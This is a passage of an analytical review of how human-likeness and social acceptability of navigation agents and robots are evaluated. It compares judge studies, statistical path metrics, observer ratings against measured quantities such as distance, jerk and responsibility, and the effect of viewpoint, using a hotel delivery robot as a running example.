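Milani and colleagues asked judges which clip showed movement more like a human's in the real world, but not all judges answered that question. In a sample of 53 explanations, only two were clearly about the real world, 11 were about how people play games, and the rest could have been about either. The difference matters because jumping off a high ledge is normal in a game but would injure a real person.

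### Certainty without accuracy

Judges of the new agent were right about half the time and judges of the symbolic agent five times out of six, but both groups gave the same median certainty rating, close to "somewhat certain". The median ratings therefore did not indicate which group was more accurate. Viewers who compared policies in the earlier experiments were similarly poor at judging how much they had learned.

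Milani and colleagues suggest that clip length affected judges' certainty. The symbolic agent's clips averaged 8.3 seconds and the hybrid agent's 15.3 seconds, so judges of the symbolic agent may have felt that they hadn't seen enough. This could well explain why they were less certain than judges of the hybrid agent, even though they were just as accurate.

The more important result is how certain judges were when they did no better than chance, and clip length doesn't explain it. Milani and colleagues don't report clip length for the new agent. If its clips were long, the extra viewing time may have kept judges certain even as their accuracy fell. If the clips were short, these judges had a harder task than judges of the symbolic agent and no more time, so they should have been less certain than they were. In both cases, their certainty depended on something other than accuracy. Showing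 judges the same runs cut to different lengths would test the clip-length explanation directly.

This result compares the medians of three groups, so it doesn't show whether individual judges were more often correct when they were more certain. In Devlin and colleagues' study, the more accurate group was also significantly more certain, averaging 2.1 against the other group's 2.6 on the same scale. Judges in both studies were less certain about the symbolic agent than about the hybrid one, which suggests that something about the symbolic agent's clips made people hesitate. But neither agent in the earlier study fooled the judges, so that study couldn't show how certain people are when they are guessing.

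### Comparing paths statistically

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, replaced the judges with a calculation. They cut each run into short overlapping stretches of 4 to 32 time steps and shifted every stretch so that it started from the same point. This leaves a large collection of small movements, such as a straight dash or a slow curve, for the person and another for the agent. The distance between the two collections is the maximum mean discrepancy,

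$$\mathrm{MMD} = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are stretches by the person, $y$ and $y'$ are stretches by the agent, and $k$ is a similarity score that is 1 for identical stretches and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the person's stretches have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other, the agent's 0.7, and the person's to the agent's 0.5. The distance is then 0.6 + 0.7 − 1.0 = 0.3. If the last similarity were 0.65, the distance would be zero.

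Two samples from the same person also differ a little by chance, so the test needs a baseline for the distance between person and agent. It draws a small sample from each collection, computes the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. It then pools the collections and does the same with pairs of samples from the pool. If the person and the agent move alike, pooling makes no difference. The score is the share of pooled distances that exceed a chosen percentile of the person-agent distances. With the 10th percentile, the score is about 90% when the two move identically and 0% when they move very differently.

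The method is adapted from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "person" and "agent" among the stretches to measure how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the one observed. Colbert and Saeedi found this test too sensitive for ranking agents, because almost every comparison gave a p-value of zero. They reduced its sensitivity by using small samples drawn with replacement.

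On Devlin and colleagues' recordings, with stretches of 16 steps, the method scored two random halves of the human runs at 90% against each other, the hybrid agent at 21% against the human runs, and the symbolic agent at 9%. Judges who compared the two agents directly ranked them in the same order, though with only two agents a random ranking would match half the time.

The calculation used 100 human runs and 50 by each agent, while each judge saw only six pairs of clips with a person in them. In principle, it can therefore detect a habit too slight or rare for a viewer to notice, such as always turning by the same few angles. These recordings can't show whether it does, because judges could already tell both agents from people. Milani and colleagues have since published recordings of the agent that passed, which would make a better test. The calculation also leaves out the camera's direction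 and the location on the map, which viewers can see, so it would miss a sudden swing of the view or a strange route made up of ordinary movements.

### Is human-like navigation good navigation?

Colbert and Saeedi also built a maze in which a character collects tokens and avoids enemies, and measured performance as well as similarity. Two people, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and a conventional route planner each played 40 mazes. The planner knew where the tokens were and always headed for the nearest one.

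| | Tokens collected | Falls per maze | Attacks suffered per maze | Steps per maze segment | Similarity to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 100% | 0.03 | 0.40 | 190 | 79% (to person 2) |
| Person 2 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.58 | 222 | 79% (to person 1) |
| Learned agent | 96% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 288 | 75% |
| Route planner | 100% | 0.00 | 1.55 | 163 | 0% |

The route planner was the fastest of the four, never fell and collected everything, but its movements were nothing like a person's. The learned agent was the slowest, fell most often and missed some tokens, but it resembled the people almost as much as they resembled each other. Choosing the more human-like of the two agents would therefore have meant choosing the slower and less complete one. However, that agent earned more of the possible reward, 90% against the route planner's 85%, and enemies caught it less than half as often.

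The judging studies used task performance mainly to show that their agents were competent. Devlin and colleagues report that the hybrid agent reached the goal about 10% faster than the symbolic one. Milani and colleagues' three agents all ended training at about 60 steps, or 12 seconds, per goal. The judges' accuracy fell from 83% to 50% with no gain in speed, so an agent can look much more human without reaching its goal any faster.

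These navigation agents are old by now, since both studies trained them with an algorithm from 2017. The newer tests seem to concern simulated robot hands instead. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, had 19 judges compare people and agents at tasks such as opening a door and hammering a nail. Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization*, repeated the test with 22 judges and a refined method called HiMAQ, which restricts an agent to short sequences of moves learned from human demonstrations. Both papers report success rates next to the share of trials in which the agent fooled the judge. The later one includes these four agents:

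| Agent | Success rate | Judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| RLPD, a reinforcement learning method | 68% | 25% |
| RLPD with HiMAQ | 61% | 43% |
| IQL, another such method, with HiMAQ | 68% | 38% |
| Imitation of people, without rewards | 11% | 24% |

RLPD succeeded six times as often as the imitator, but judges mistook it for a human about as rarely. Guo and colleagues report that it opened the door in 96% of attempts, by pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. One judge complained that it "opened the door rudely".

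Across all ten agents that Luqman and colleagues tested, however, human-likeness and success have a rank correlation of about 0.7, largely because the agents that could hardly do the tasks also looked least human. Human-likeness might help to weed out bad policies, but it would be a poor way to choose among good ones. RLPD, for example, tied for the highest success rate but came seventh at fooling judges.

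The judges also had very little evidence of how often each agent failed. Luqman and colleagues recorded 25 runs of each agent on each task, ranked them by a mixture of success and human-likeness, and took the clips from the top five. An agent that succeeded in only 5 of its 25 runs could have filled all five places with successes.

A more general problem is that these tests use a person as the standard, and people make mistakes. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that Turing's test can misjudge a machine because some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour is inhuman. If one of the hotel's staff steered the delivery robot by remote control and occasionally clipped a luggage trolley, a policy that did the same would be hard to tell from the person, and a policy that never touched anything might stand out. Ratings of how natural a robot looks carry a similar risk.

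Some of the qualities that make movement look human are useful in themselves. The penalties that Milani and colleagues added for hitting walls and turning suddenly would probably improve a delivery robot. A hotel that wants those qualities can count collisions and measure turns, or ask viewers about them without asking whether the robot moves like a person.

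## Observer ratings compared with measured quantities in social navigation

A viewer's opinion that a robot moved considerately can't be checked against a correct answer, unlike a guess about whether a person or a program was steering. Researchers have instead measured a set of runs, asked people to rate the same runs, and looked at whether the ratings agree with the measurements.

A measured quantity can't match every observer's rating if observers rate the same run differently, so it helps to know first how consistent observers are.

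### How consistent the raters are

*Missteps in Robot Social Navigation* (Sutcliffe, Pineau and Tenenholtz, 2015) describes an early study. A camera near the ceiling filmed a powered wheelchair as someone drove it along a hallway past three actors, deliberately varying the driving. Eight roboticists then compared 70 pairs of videos and picked the better behaviour in each. On average, the more popular video in a pair received 77.4% of the votes. If all eight had voted at random, the average would have been about 64%, because one video usually gets more votes by chance. The 77.4% figure implies that any two of these experts would agree on roughly two-thirds of the pairs, compared with half under random voting.

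Sutcliffe and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict individual votes. The best version used the wheelchair's turning speed, how abruptly that speed changed, and the distance to people. It was right 72.5% of the time, though this estimate is rough, with a reported margin of 25 percentage points either way. No formula could have done much better, since one that always matched the majority vote would have been right about 77% of the time.

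Later studies measure agreement with a weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two sets of scores and $D_e$ the disagreement one would get by pairing the same scores at random. If two raters' scores differ by half as much as randomly paired scores would, kappa is 0.5. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored robot navigation scenes, and each pair of raters had at least 609 scenes in common. On the first of two questions, each rater's scores for 200 repeated scenes matched almost perfectly by the conventional scale, and most pairs of raters agreed substantially. Consistency was generally lower on the second question, which involved how efficiently the robot moved towards its goal. The paper suggests that people may simply differ about how a robot ought to do that.

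Pirk and colleagues tested whether ratings from their questionnaire protocol stay the same when the place or date changes. They staged each of five encounters in two parts of a building, with ten runs in each part. The average rating for a robot coming straight at a person was 2.9 in both places, and the average for a meeting at a blind corner was 3.1 in one and 2.7 in the other. One participant also walked towards the robot 90 times, on different dates, and the average ratings for the three sets of 30 runs were 2.5, 2.4 and 2.6.

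These averages combine five questions, and the answers to single questions varied much more than the averages did. For the statement "The robot nearly collided with me", the three sets averaged 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0 on a five-level scale. Either the participant's standard changed or the robot came closer on some dates than on others. The paper doesn't report the distances that would show which happened. A hotel that cares mostly about near-collisions shouldn't rely on the stability of the overall score.

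Consistent ratings can also be uninformative. In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024), hospital physicians watched ten videos of an assistive robot and rated its behaviour about 82% acceptable on average. No video stood out, even though the robot blocked a person's way in one and stopped in the middle of a crowd during an emergency in another. The paper concludes that people would tolerate such behaviour. That is possible, but the ratings would look the same if the physicians had approved of the robot in general and paid little attention to how it moved.

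### Sorting runs by metrics and by ratings

*Metrics vs Surveys*, by Trepella and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of ratings and measurements. They drove a small wheeled robot, limited to 0.6 m/s, through a 4 by 5 metre laboratory while motion-capture cameras tracked it and the people around it. The eight scenarios included passing in a corridor, overtaking, three kinds of crossing and a person who deliberately got in the way. The robot made three runs in each, with settings chosen to make its behaviour more or less considerate.

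Seventy people then watched overhead animations of the 24 runs, which convey speed and distance but not what it is like to stand next to the robot. They rated four qualities from 1 to 5: unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and "avoidance foresight", meaning how early the robot adjusts to avoid people. The ratings differed significantly between the three runs in every scenario. This shows that the ratings weren't random, but not that they were accurate, although Trepella and colleagues take it as evidence that the survey is a sound benchmark.

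The researchers computed eleven metrics from the tracking data. Four were ordinary navigation measures: time to goal, path length, average speed and the total angle the robot turned. The other seven described its effect on people. Five of these were the average distance to the nearest person and the shares of time it spent in that person's intimate, personal, social and public space. The other two were versions of "social work", which comes from a model that treats people's wish to keep apart as a repelling force.

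To compare the two kinds of data, Trepella and colleagues let a clustering algorithm divide the 24 runs into two groups of similar runs, once by ratings and once by metrics. They then checked how well the two divisions matched, using the adjusted Rand index. This index looks at pairs of runs. Two divisions agree about a pair if both put its runs in the same group or both put them in different groups. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which they agree and $E$ is the share expected by chance for groups of the same sizes, then

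$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{R - E}{1 - E}.$$

The adjusted Rand index is 1 when two divisions of the runs are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the ratings divide 24 runs into groups of 12 and 12, the metrics divide them into groups of 13 and 11, and 21 runs fall in matching groups. The two divisions then agree on 213 of the 276 pairs of runs, or 77%, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the index is (0.77 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.54.

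With all eleven metrics, the index was −0.04, no better than chance. Scaling may explain part of this. Trepella and colleagues rescaled each metric within its scenario, so that the best of the three runs always got 1, but only divided the ratings by 5. If viewers disliked all three runs through the narrow turn, the ratings would put them in the same group, while the rescaled metrics would still show one as the best.

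They then tried every combination of the eleven metrics, 2,047 in all. The best one reached 0.54, the value in the example above. It combined average speed, social work per second, average distance to the nearest person, and the shares of time spent in intimate and personal space. The next two reached 0.42.

The 0.54 is optimistic because the search picked and scored the winner on the same 24 runs. For groups of about the sizes in the example, a random division would reach 0.54 roughly once in 1,550 tries, so we would expect 2,047 independent tries to reach it at least once. The real combinations overlap and often give similar divisions, so they amount to fewer than 2,047 separate chances, but it's hard to say how many fewer. Shuffling the ratings among the runs and repeating the whole search, a thousand times over, would show how high the best index gets by chance. If it is often above 0.5,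 the original result means little. Testing the five chosen metrics on new runs would be better still.

### Distance matters, and smoothness is hard to measure

The results for single metrics don't depend on that search. Trepella and colleagues reported a link only if two kinds of rank correlation were both significant and reasonably strong. Distance to people and the time spent in their space were linked with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. Average speed was linked only with foresight. With 44 combinations of metric and quality, one or two links could be due to chance, but the role of distance is plausible and appears in other studies.

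In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers each met a robot head-on in a hallway five times and rated their own comfort from 1 to 5. The robot moved at 1.4 m/s for half the volunteers and 2.8 m/s for the others. An operator steered it by remote control, though the volunteers believed it was autonomous. Average comfort was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort rose steeply as the closest distance between robot and volunteer increased to about half a metre, then levelled off. Its links with speed and distance were both significant but moderate, at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

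Jafari and colleagues combined six such measurements into a predictor of comfort with an odds ratio of 3.67. This means that the odds of being comfortable are 3.67 times as high for people the predictor classes as comfortable as for those it classes as uncomfortable. The researchers mistakenly explain it as meaning that a person classed as comfortable is almost four times as likely to be comfortable as uncomfortable. If half of the people classed as uncomfortable were in fact comfortable, about 79% of those classed as comfortable would be. The predictor therefore provides some information about comfort, but it is a poor substitute for asking people how they feel.

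The metrics in *Metrics vs Surveys* captured smoothness less well than any other quality. Only time to goal showed a sufficient link to it, although one would expect total turning angle to reflect smoothness. Total turning is probably the wrong measurement. A robot that makes one wide, gentle detour can turn through the same total angle as one that twitches left and right all the way, and a robot that stops and starts along a straight line doesn't turn at all. The wheelchair study had more success measuring how abruptly the turning speed changed, which would distinguish the detour from the twitching.

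People seem to care about how smoothly a robot moves. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), people walked past robots steered by remote control or by one of two automatic methods, then rated their own comfort and the robot's smoothness, distance and speed. They found remote control the most comfortable. Of the two automatic methods, they preferred the one that also took into account how soon the robot and the walker would meet, although it was slower. Smoother movement may explain the preference for remote control, according to the paper's analysis of the ratings.

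### A score learned from ratings

One can train a model to predict people's ratings instead of looking for a formula that happens to match them. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* did this for whole runs. Its dataset began with 182 real and 4,245 simulated runs, and removing walls from some scenes brought the total to 7,472. Raters watched each run from above, read a short description of the robot's task, and moved a slider between "extremely bad" (0) and "extremely good" (1).

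Forty-nine people scored 6,481 runs, but the final dataset contains only 4,402, from 22 of them. Everyone was supposed to score the same 15 control runs, five of them twice. Fifteen people didn't finish these, and the researchers dropped another 12 for contradicting themselves, deviating from the group average, or both. The thresholds were lenient, since a rater could stay with a kappa of 0.1 between their first and second answers, barely better than chance. However, five repeated runs are too few to measure this agreement well.

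Removing raters who contradict themselves makes sense, but removing raters who disagree with the group is riskier. They may have clicked carelessly, or they may mind robots more than most people do. In either case, removing them increases agreement among the remaining raters, and the model is then trained on the opinions of people who agree with one another.

The model's input is a step-by-step record of a run, including the robot's position and speed, any collisions, its distance to people and some numbers describing the task. On runs left out of training, its score differed from an individual rater's by 0.16 on average. On the control runs, also left out of training, its score differed from the average of all the raters' scores by only 0.05. Much of the 0.16 therefore seems to come from differences between individual raters, which no single score could predict.

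The researchers also compared the model and the usual metrics with the human scores:

| Measure | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Learned score | 0.68 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.42 |
| Minimum distance to people | 0.40 |
| Collisions with people | −0.37 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.28 |
| Directness of the path | 0.05 |
| Total turning angle | 0.04 |

The last two values aren't significantly different from zero, so total turning failed again. The learned score has an advantage here because its model was trained on ratings by the same people and takes several of the other measures as inputs. A fairer comparison would be with a weighted sum of the usual metrics, fitted to the same ratings.

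### Eight controllers in one laboratory

A hotel choosing a robot needs to know whether ratings and measurements rank the available policies in the same order. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the same robot model and eight scenarios as *Metrics vs Surveys*, but with eight controllers, each run five times per scenario, for a total of 320 runs. None of the controllers were learned, and most combined a conventional planner with different penalties for disturbing people. Thirty people took part in the runs and rated the robot's safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight without knowing which controller was in use.

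The paper reports a strong link between distance and rated safety in two scenarios, Passing and Crossing 1. Its tables of averages allow the same calculation for all seven scenarios in which people rated safety:

| Scenario | Rank correlation between distance and rated safety | Same controller first on both? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 0.8 | Yes |
| Overtaking | 0.4 | No |
| Crossing 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
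| Crossing 2 | −0.4 | No |
| Crossing 3 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Narrow turn | 0.5 | No |
| Mixed | 0.2 | No |

The paper discusses the two scenarios with the strongest links between distance and rated safety. In Crossing 2, where two people cross from opposite sides, the controller that kept the greatest average distance got the lowest safety rating. With only eight controllers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 in magnitude to be significant, so the −0.4 and the 0.6 could both easily be chance. Distance and rated safety are probably correlated in general, but not closely enough for distance to replace the ratings.

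In Crossing 1, the controller that stayed furthest from people got the highest safety rating, 4.1 out of 5, but only 1.3 for naturalness, which the survey defined as smoothness. Trepella and colleagues attribute the low naturalness rating to its stuttering motion. It took nearly 23 seconds to reach the goal, while the others took between 11 and 15, but its total turning angle was among the lowest. Across the eight controllers in this scenario, naturalness has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with shorter times to goal and only about 0.4 with less turning. If viewers in the earlier study also saw robots that kept stopping, this could explain why time to goal was the only metric linked with smoothness there.

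The controllers with the highest ratings were often not the most reliable. One controller reached its goal in all 40 of its runs, yet its overall rating in the Passing scenario was the second lowest of the eight. At the narrow turn, the controller with the highest overall rating had failed in two of its five runs. The survey asked participants to rate the robot's behaviour regardless of whether it arrived, so these ratings aren't necessarily mistakes. A hotel that chose a controller by these ratings alone could end up with one that people like but that often fails to complete deliveries.

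The statistics also limit conclusions about the individual controllers. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant differences in the human ratings were at the narrow turn, where people found the stuttering controller less natural than two of the others. The paper describes the remaining rankings as tendencies.

### Who gave way

Common metrics can also give a robot a good score for people's courtesy, and better measurements of distance wouldn't fix this. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (Wenzel and Probst, 2025) points out that people readily step aside for a robot that ignores them, so the run ends without a collision.

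In one simulation, a robot and a human started 20 metres apart, each heading for the other's starting point. Either could give way or carry straight on.

| Who gives way | Average distance when passing | Robot's maximum jerk | Conflict intensity | Responsibility (robot, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10.26 | 0, 0 |
| Only the human | 1.18 | 0 | 4.91 | 0, 1 |
| Only the robot | 1.18 | 0.88 | 4.91 | 1, 0 |
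| Both | 1.54 | 0.89 | 3.89 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The passing distance is the same whether the human or the robot gives way. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a common measure of smoothness. An inconsiderate robot scores better on it because driving straight on is perfectly smooth.

The last two columns are Wenzel and Probst's proposals. At each moment, they calculate how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity. If that distance is $p$ and the sum of their radii is $s$, the conflict potential is

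$$C = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{p}{s}\right).$$

Conflict potential is 1 for a head-on course and 0 for a course that just misses. For two agents with radii of 0.3 m who are due to pass with their centres 0.15 m apart, it is 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 0.75. Conflict intensity is the conflict potential added up over time, so settling a conflict early keeps it low. Responsibility measures how much of the initial conflict each agent removed, by comparing the conflict potential at each step with what it would have been if that agent hadn't changed its velocity.

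Nobody rated these simulated encounters, so the study can't show whether the new measures match people's opinions. *Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) extends the method to cover the build-up of a conflict as well as its resolution, and adds a measure of how much each agent makes the conflict worse. It names evaluating human interactions as the next step. For now, it is plausible that responsibility is something people notice that distance doesn't measure.

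### Better predictions without greater comfort

In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) measured responsibility, along with many other quantities, with real people. They mainly wanted to know whether a robot that predicts people's movements more accurately is also better to work beside. Pairs of participants built towers of blocks in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove back and forth between them. Half of the 80 participants worked beside a 24.5 kg robot at the University of Michigan, and half beside a 227 kg robot at a laboratory in Toulouse.

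Each pair did the task five times. The robot used the same controller each time but a different method of predicting people's movements, except in one run, when it ignored people. Prediction error, usually measured as the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions, ranged from 0.93 to 1.51 metres. It had no significant link with the discomfort or workload that participants reported. People and the robot together got slightly less done when predictions were more accurate.

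In Toulouse, a method called CoHAN, which assumes that people will cooperate in avoiding collisions, had an average error of 0.95 metres, compared with 1.25 metres for assuming that everyone stands still. Yet across the two sites, participants reported more discomfort with CoHAN. Stratton and colleagues suggest that the size of an error matters less than its kind. A robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to pass in front of them and block their way.

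The responsibility measurements may explain why assuming cooperation didn't help. At both sites, the robot did more to avoid collisions than people did. In Michigan, people's average responsibility was slightly below zero, meaning their movements tended to make a collision with the robot more likely. Wenzel and Probst's accommodating human is therefore not a safe assumption, at least in a small space where people have a job to do and the robot is easy to ignore. Stratton and colleagues used responsibility to explain how well the prediction methods performed, but didn't compare it with the ratings.

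The study also used the smoothness of people's walking as a sign of comfort, but this did not match the comfort they reported. People walked most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, but reported more discomfort with it than with a robot that used a learned prediction model. Similarly, participants in Michigan walked more smoothly and got more done than those in Toulouse, but reported more discomfort. One participant found the robot that ignored people "more predictable", so perhaps a robot that never reacts is easy to plan around but still unpleasant to be near.

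### Two explanations for a mismatch

Suppose Robot A keeps further from the hotel's guests than Robot B, but people rate Robot A lower. The first step is to rule out chance, because these studies have few runs and ratings for each policy. If the mismatch persists with more data, there are two ways to interpret it.

The metric may omit something that people are right to notice, in which case the remedy would be a better metric. An omission is the more natural explanation for the stuttering controller, because the people who rated it lower had been in the room with it. The same explanation would apply to a robot that makes everyone else step aside.

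Alternatively, the raters may be reacting to something that doesn't matter to the people affected. If Robot A wanders through an empty corner of the lobby on its way to the lifts, it may look clumsy on video without bothering any guests. A metric trained on these ratings would penalise harmless behaviour. *Metrics vs Surveys* can't rule this out, because it surveyed only outside viewers. RESONATE surveyed only the people in the scene, so it can't show whether outside viewers would have objected to other things.

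To separate the two explanations, researchers need tracking data and ratings of the same runs from both participants and outside viewers. They could then compare runs with similar distances and travel times to see how much a feature such as stuttering lowers each group's ratings. If it lowers both groups' ratings, the metric should include it. If it lowers only the viewers' ratings, it is probably a matter of appearance. If it lowers only the participants' ratings, the viewers have missed something, and a better metric would have to be based on participants' ratings.

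The tracked paths and participants' ratings for all 320 RESONATE runs are public, and Trepella and colleagues have turned tracked paths into animations for a survey. Doing the same for the RESONATE runs would provide the missing outside ratings with little extra work. It would also provide new runs on which to test the five metrics from the earlier search. However, each run has ratings from only a few participants, so only large differences would be detectable.

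Features also occur together in existing runs. The stuttering controller was slow as well, so people may have minded the delay more than the stops. An experiment could send the robot along the same route with the same closest distance and total time, once at a steady speed and once with pauses, in random order. Researchers would still need to ask the people present, because how people move can give the wrong impression, as it did with the robot that ignored them.

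## Watching from outside compared with being next to the robot

Most of the viewers in these experiments were never near the robot they were judging. *Metrics vs Surveys*, for example, showed people overhead animations of its 24 runs. A hotel could similarly show viewers footage from a camera above the lobby. If these viewers rated robots more generously than guests did, that wouldn't affect the hotel's choice between two robots, as long as the extra generosity was the same for both.

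Suppose overhead viewers give Robot A 4.2 points for considerate behaviour and Robot B 4.0. If people beside the robots rate both 0.6 points lower, A still leads by 0.2. If they rate A 0.9 lower and B 0.3 lower, B leads by 0.4. The order reverses only if the leader's score drops more than its rival's and the difference between the drops exceeds the original gap.

### The same path from three viewpoints

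*Point of View* tested this in virtual reality with 24 participants. Two groups of three pedestrians walked towards each other while a robot drove through. The headset showed the scene from overhead, from the viewpoint of the pedestrian closest to the robot's path, or from that of the pedestrian farthest from it. The robot passed about 0.95 m from the closest pedestrian and about 2.53 m from the farthest.

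The robot followed one of two fixed paths, one from a conventional planner and the other from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which changed lanes earlier. In a third version, the robot took the learned policy's path but nodded at the participant from about 2.5 m away. Participants rated all nine combinations on seven-point scales, using four words for sociability (warm, trustworthy, likeable, friendly) and four for disturbance (scary, creepy, uncanny, weird).

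| | Sociability: overhead | Far | Close | Disturbance: overhead | Far | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.15 | 2.39 | 2.29 | 2.80 |
| Learned policy | 3.99 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 2.31 | 1.92 | 2.51 |
| Learned policy with nod | 3.99 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 2.07 | 2.47 | 2.91 |

Participants rated both policies without the nod as less sociable from close by than from overhead, by 0.75 points for the planner and 0.49 for the learned policy. The difference in sociability between these two viewpoints was not significant (p = 0.21) in the paper's test, which pools all three versions. The nodding robot scored 0.49 points higher from close by, offsetting much of the drop in the other two. The pooled drop in sociability from the far view to the close view was significant, and participants found the robot significantly more disturbing in the close view than in either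 of the others.

Participants on average rated the learned policy as more sociable and less disturbing than the other policy without the nod from every viewpoint, although the level of the scores changed with viewpoint.

This is only mildly reassuring, because the overhead gap in sociability was only 0.09 points. The planner's score happened to drop more when rated from close by, so the gap widened to 0.35. If the two drops had been swapped, the planner would have led by 3.41 to 3.24. If people's answers vary equally from both viewpoints, confirming a gap of 0.09 also takes about 15 times as many raters as confirming one of 0.35. A hotel that tested these policies from overhead would probably have judged them equal.

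The evidence for the close-range gap isn't very strong either. Its p-value of 0.009 is one of six from similar tests, and the simplest correction for multiple tests, multiplying by six, raises it to 0.053. Each policy also contributed only one path through one scene, so, as with the six clips in the crowd-navigation experiment, adding raters wouldn't show whether the learned policy would also look better on other crossings.

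### What the nod changed

The nod made no difference to the sociability score from overhead, but among the simulated pedestrians it produced a sizeable increase, of 0.98 from close by and 0.71 from farther off. The close-range increase is significant without correction for the number of tests. The paper's text describes the far-view increase as non-significant, though its table gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.047.

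The order of the disturbance ratings reversed, with the nodding robot rated the least disturbing of the three from overhead and the most disturbing from both pedestrian positions. However, the nod's effect on disturbance wasn't significant from either pedestrian position, so the reversal may be chance. Participants also seem to have disagreed about the nod. In the far view, the standard deviation of the disturbance ratings rose from 0.82 to 1.65 when the robot nodded, perhaps because some people found the gesture friendly and others found it creepy.

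The robot slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, and the slower speed may account for some of the gain in sociability. To separate the two effects, the experiment would need a condition in which the robot slows down without nodding.

Sociability ratings also depended on the rater. Participants who had reported beforehand that they were more anxious about interacting with robots gave lower sociability scores, and this anxiety explained 39% of the variation between participants. Anxiety was not significantly linked to disturbance ratings. Because every participant rated every version, an anxious person would lower all the scores, not just those for one viewpoint. In a study that assigns different people to different viewpoints, one group could include more anxious people and give lower scores for that reason.

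### Taking part, and watching somebody else take part

Participants in *Point of View* saw the robot from a pedestrian's position, but it followed a fixed path and couldn't respond to them. *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) kept the first-person view but varied whether people took part.

The study had 160 people in four groups of 40. One group met a real wheeled robot in a laboratory, and another used a keyboard to steer an avatar through a simulation of the room. The other two groups watched first-person recordings of these encounters. In the first task, the person followed the robot around obstacles. In the second, the robot led the person to four pictures, moved away while they counted objects in each one, and then came back towards them.

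Whether watchers or participants rated the robot as more competent depended on the task. In the following task, people who watched the real robot on video rated its competence at 5.05 out of 7, while those who had followed it gave it 4.65. In the picture task, people who took part gave higher ratings than those who watched, 5.56 compared with 5.20 with the real and simulated robots combined. A researcher therefore couldn't correct video ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

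The averages also suggest that video made the two tasks look more alike. Among people who met the real robot, the average competence rating rose by 0.94, from 4.65 in the first task to 5.59 in the second. Among those who watched the real robot on video, it rose by only about 0.24, to about 5.29. I inferred that 5.29 from the second-task averages of 5.20 for the two video groups together and 5.11 for the group that watched the simulated robot. This comparison is between tasks, not policies, and everyone did the tasks in the same order. But if video also makes policies look more alike, as the overhead view may have done, viewers will more often call two robots equal when people beside them wouldn't.

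Participants rated the simulated robot higher than the real one for understanding people's behaviour, feelings and thoughts (2.56 against 2.23 out of 5 in the first task, and 2.79 against 2.47 in the second). This difference is the most convincing because it appeared in both tasks. Neither discomfort nor ratings of the robot's desirability as a social partner differed significantly between the groups. With so many comparisons, one or two of the significant results could be due to chance.

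Tsoi and colleagues used flyers and word of mouth to recruit the people who met the real robot, and an online platform to recruit everyone else. Differences between people recruited locally and online may therefore explain part of the difference between meeting the robot and watching it on video. People also found the simulation more frustrating and more mentally demanding, rating its mental demand at 3.15 out of 7, against 2.45 for the real environment and its videos.

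All four groups saw the same controller, so the study can't show whether video would change how people rank two policies. Woods, Walters and colleagues came closer to testing this in an earlier pilot study, *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*. They had people take part in a live trial and watch videos of the same scenario, in which a robot fetched an object and approached from different directions. They report moderate to high agreement between the live and video trials. Viewers can probably imagine fairly well whether they would like a robot to approach from the front or the side, but it may be harder to imagine how a close pass in a crowded lobby would feel.

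A proper test would need at least two policies, each seen both live and on video. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) offers a useful way to match the two settings. It staged live encounters with two versions of a robot's behaviour where the videos had been filmed, and had people start from the same place and walk in the same direction. An operator controlled the robot to keep its behaviour close to that in the videos.

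### What a bystander can tell apart

Honour and colleagues asked bystanders partly because people in the middle of an encounter may find it hard to notice their own feelings at the time. Viewers of their overhead animations tended to rate a robot that joined the back of a queue above one that cut in at the front. The reported test statistics imply that, if one viewer of each robot were picked at random, the considerate robot would get the higher rating about 71% of the time, and about 73% of the time in the scene where the robot joined a group.

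These estimates assume roughly equal group sizes and bell-shaped ratings. Each viewer saw only one kind of robot, so the percentages don't measure how often a viewer who saw both would pick the considerate one. Picking it would probably be easier for that viewer, who could compare the two directly.

The ratings didn't differ significantly in the art gallery scene, even though the conventional robot crossed the visitor's personal space, which may look minor from overhead. In virtual reality, the close view increased disturbance more clearly than it reduced sociability, so a real visitor might have objected where the bystanders saw no problem. Asking people in the visitor's position to rate the same paths would show whether they object.

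### Guessing what a follower thought

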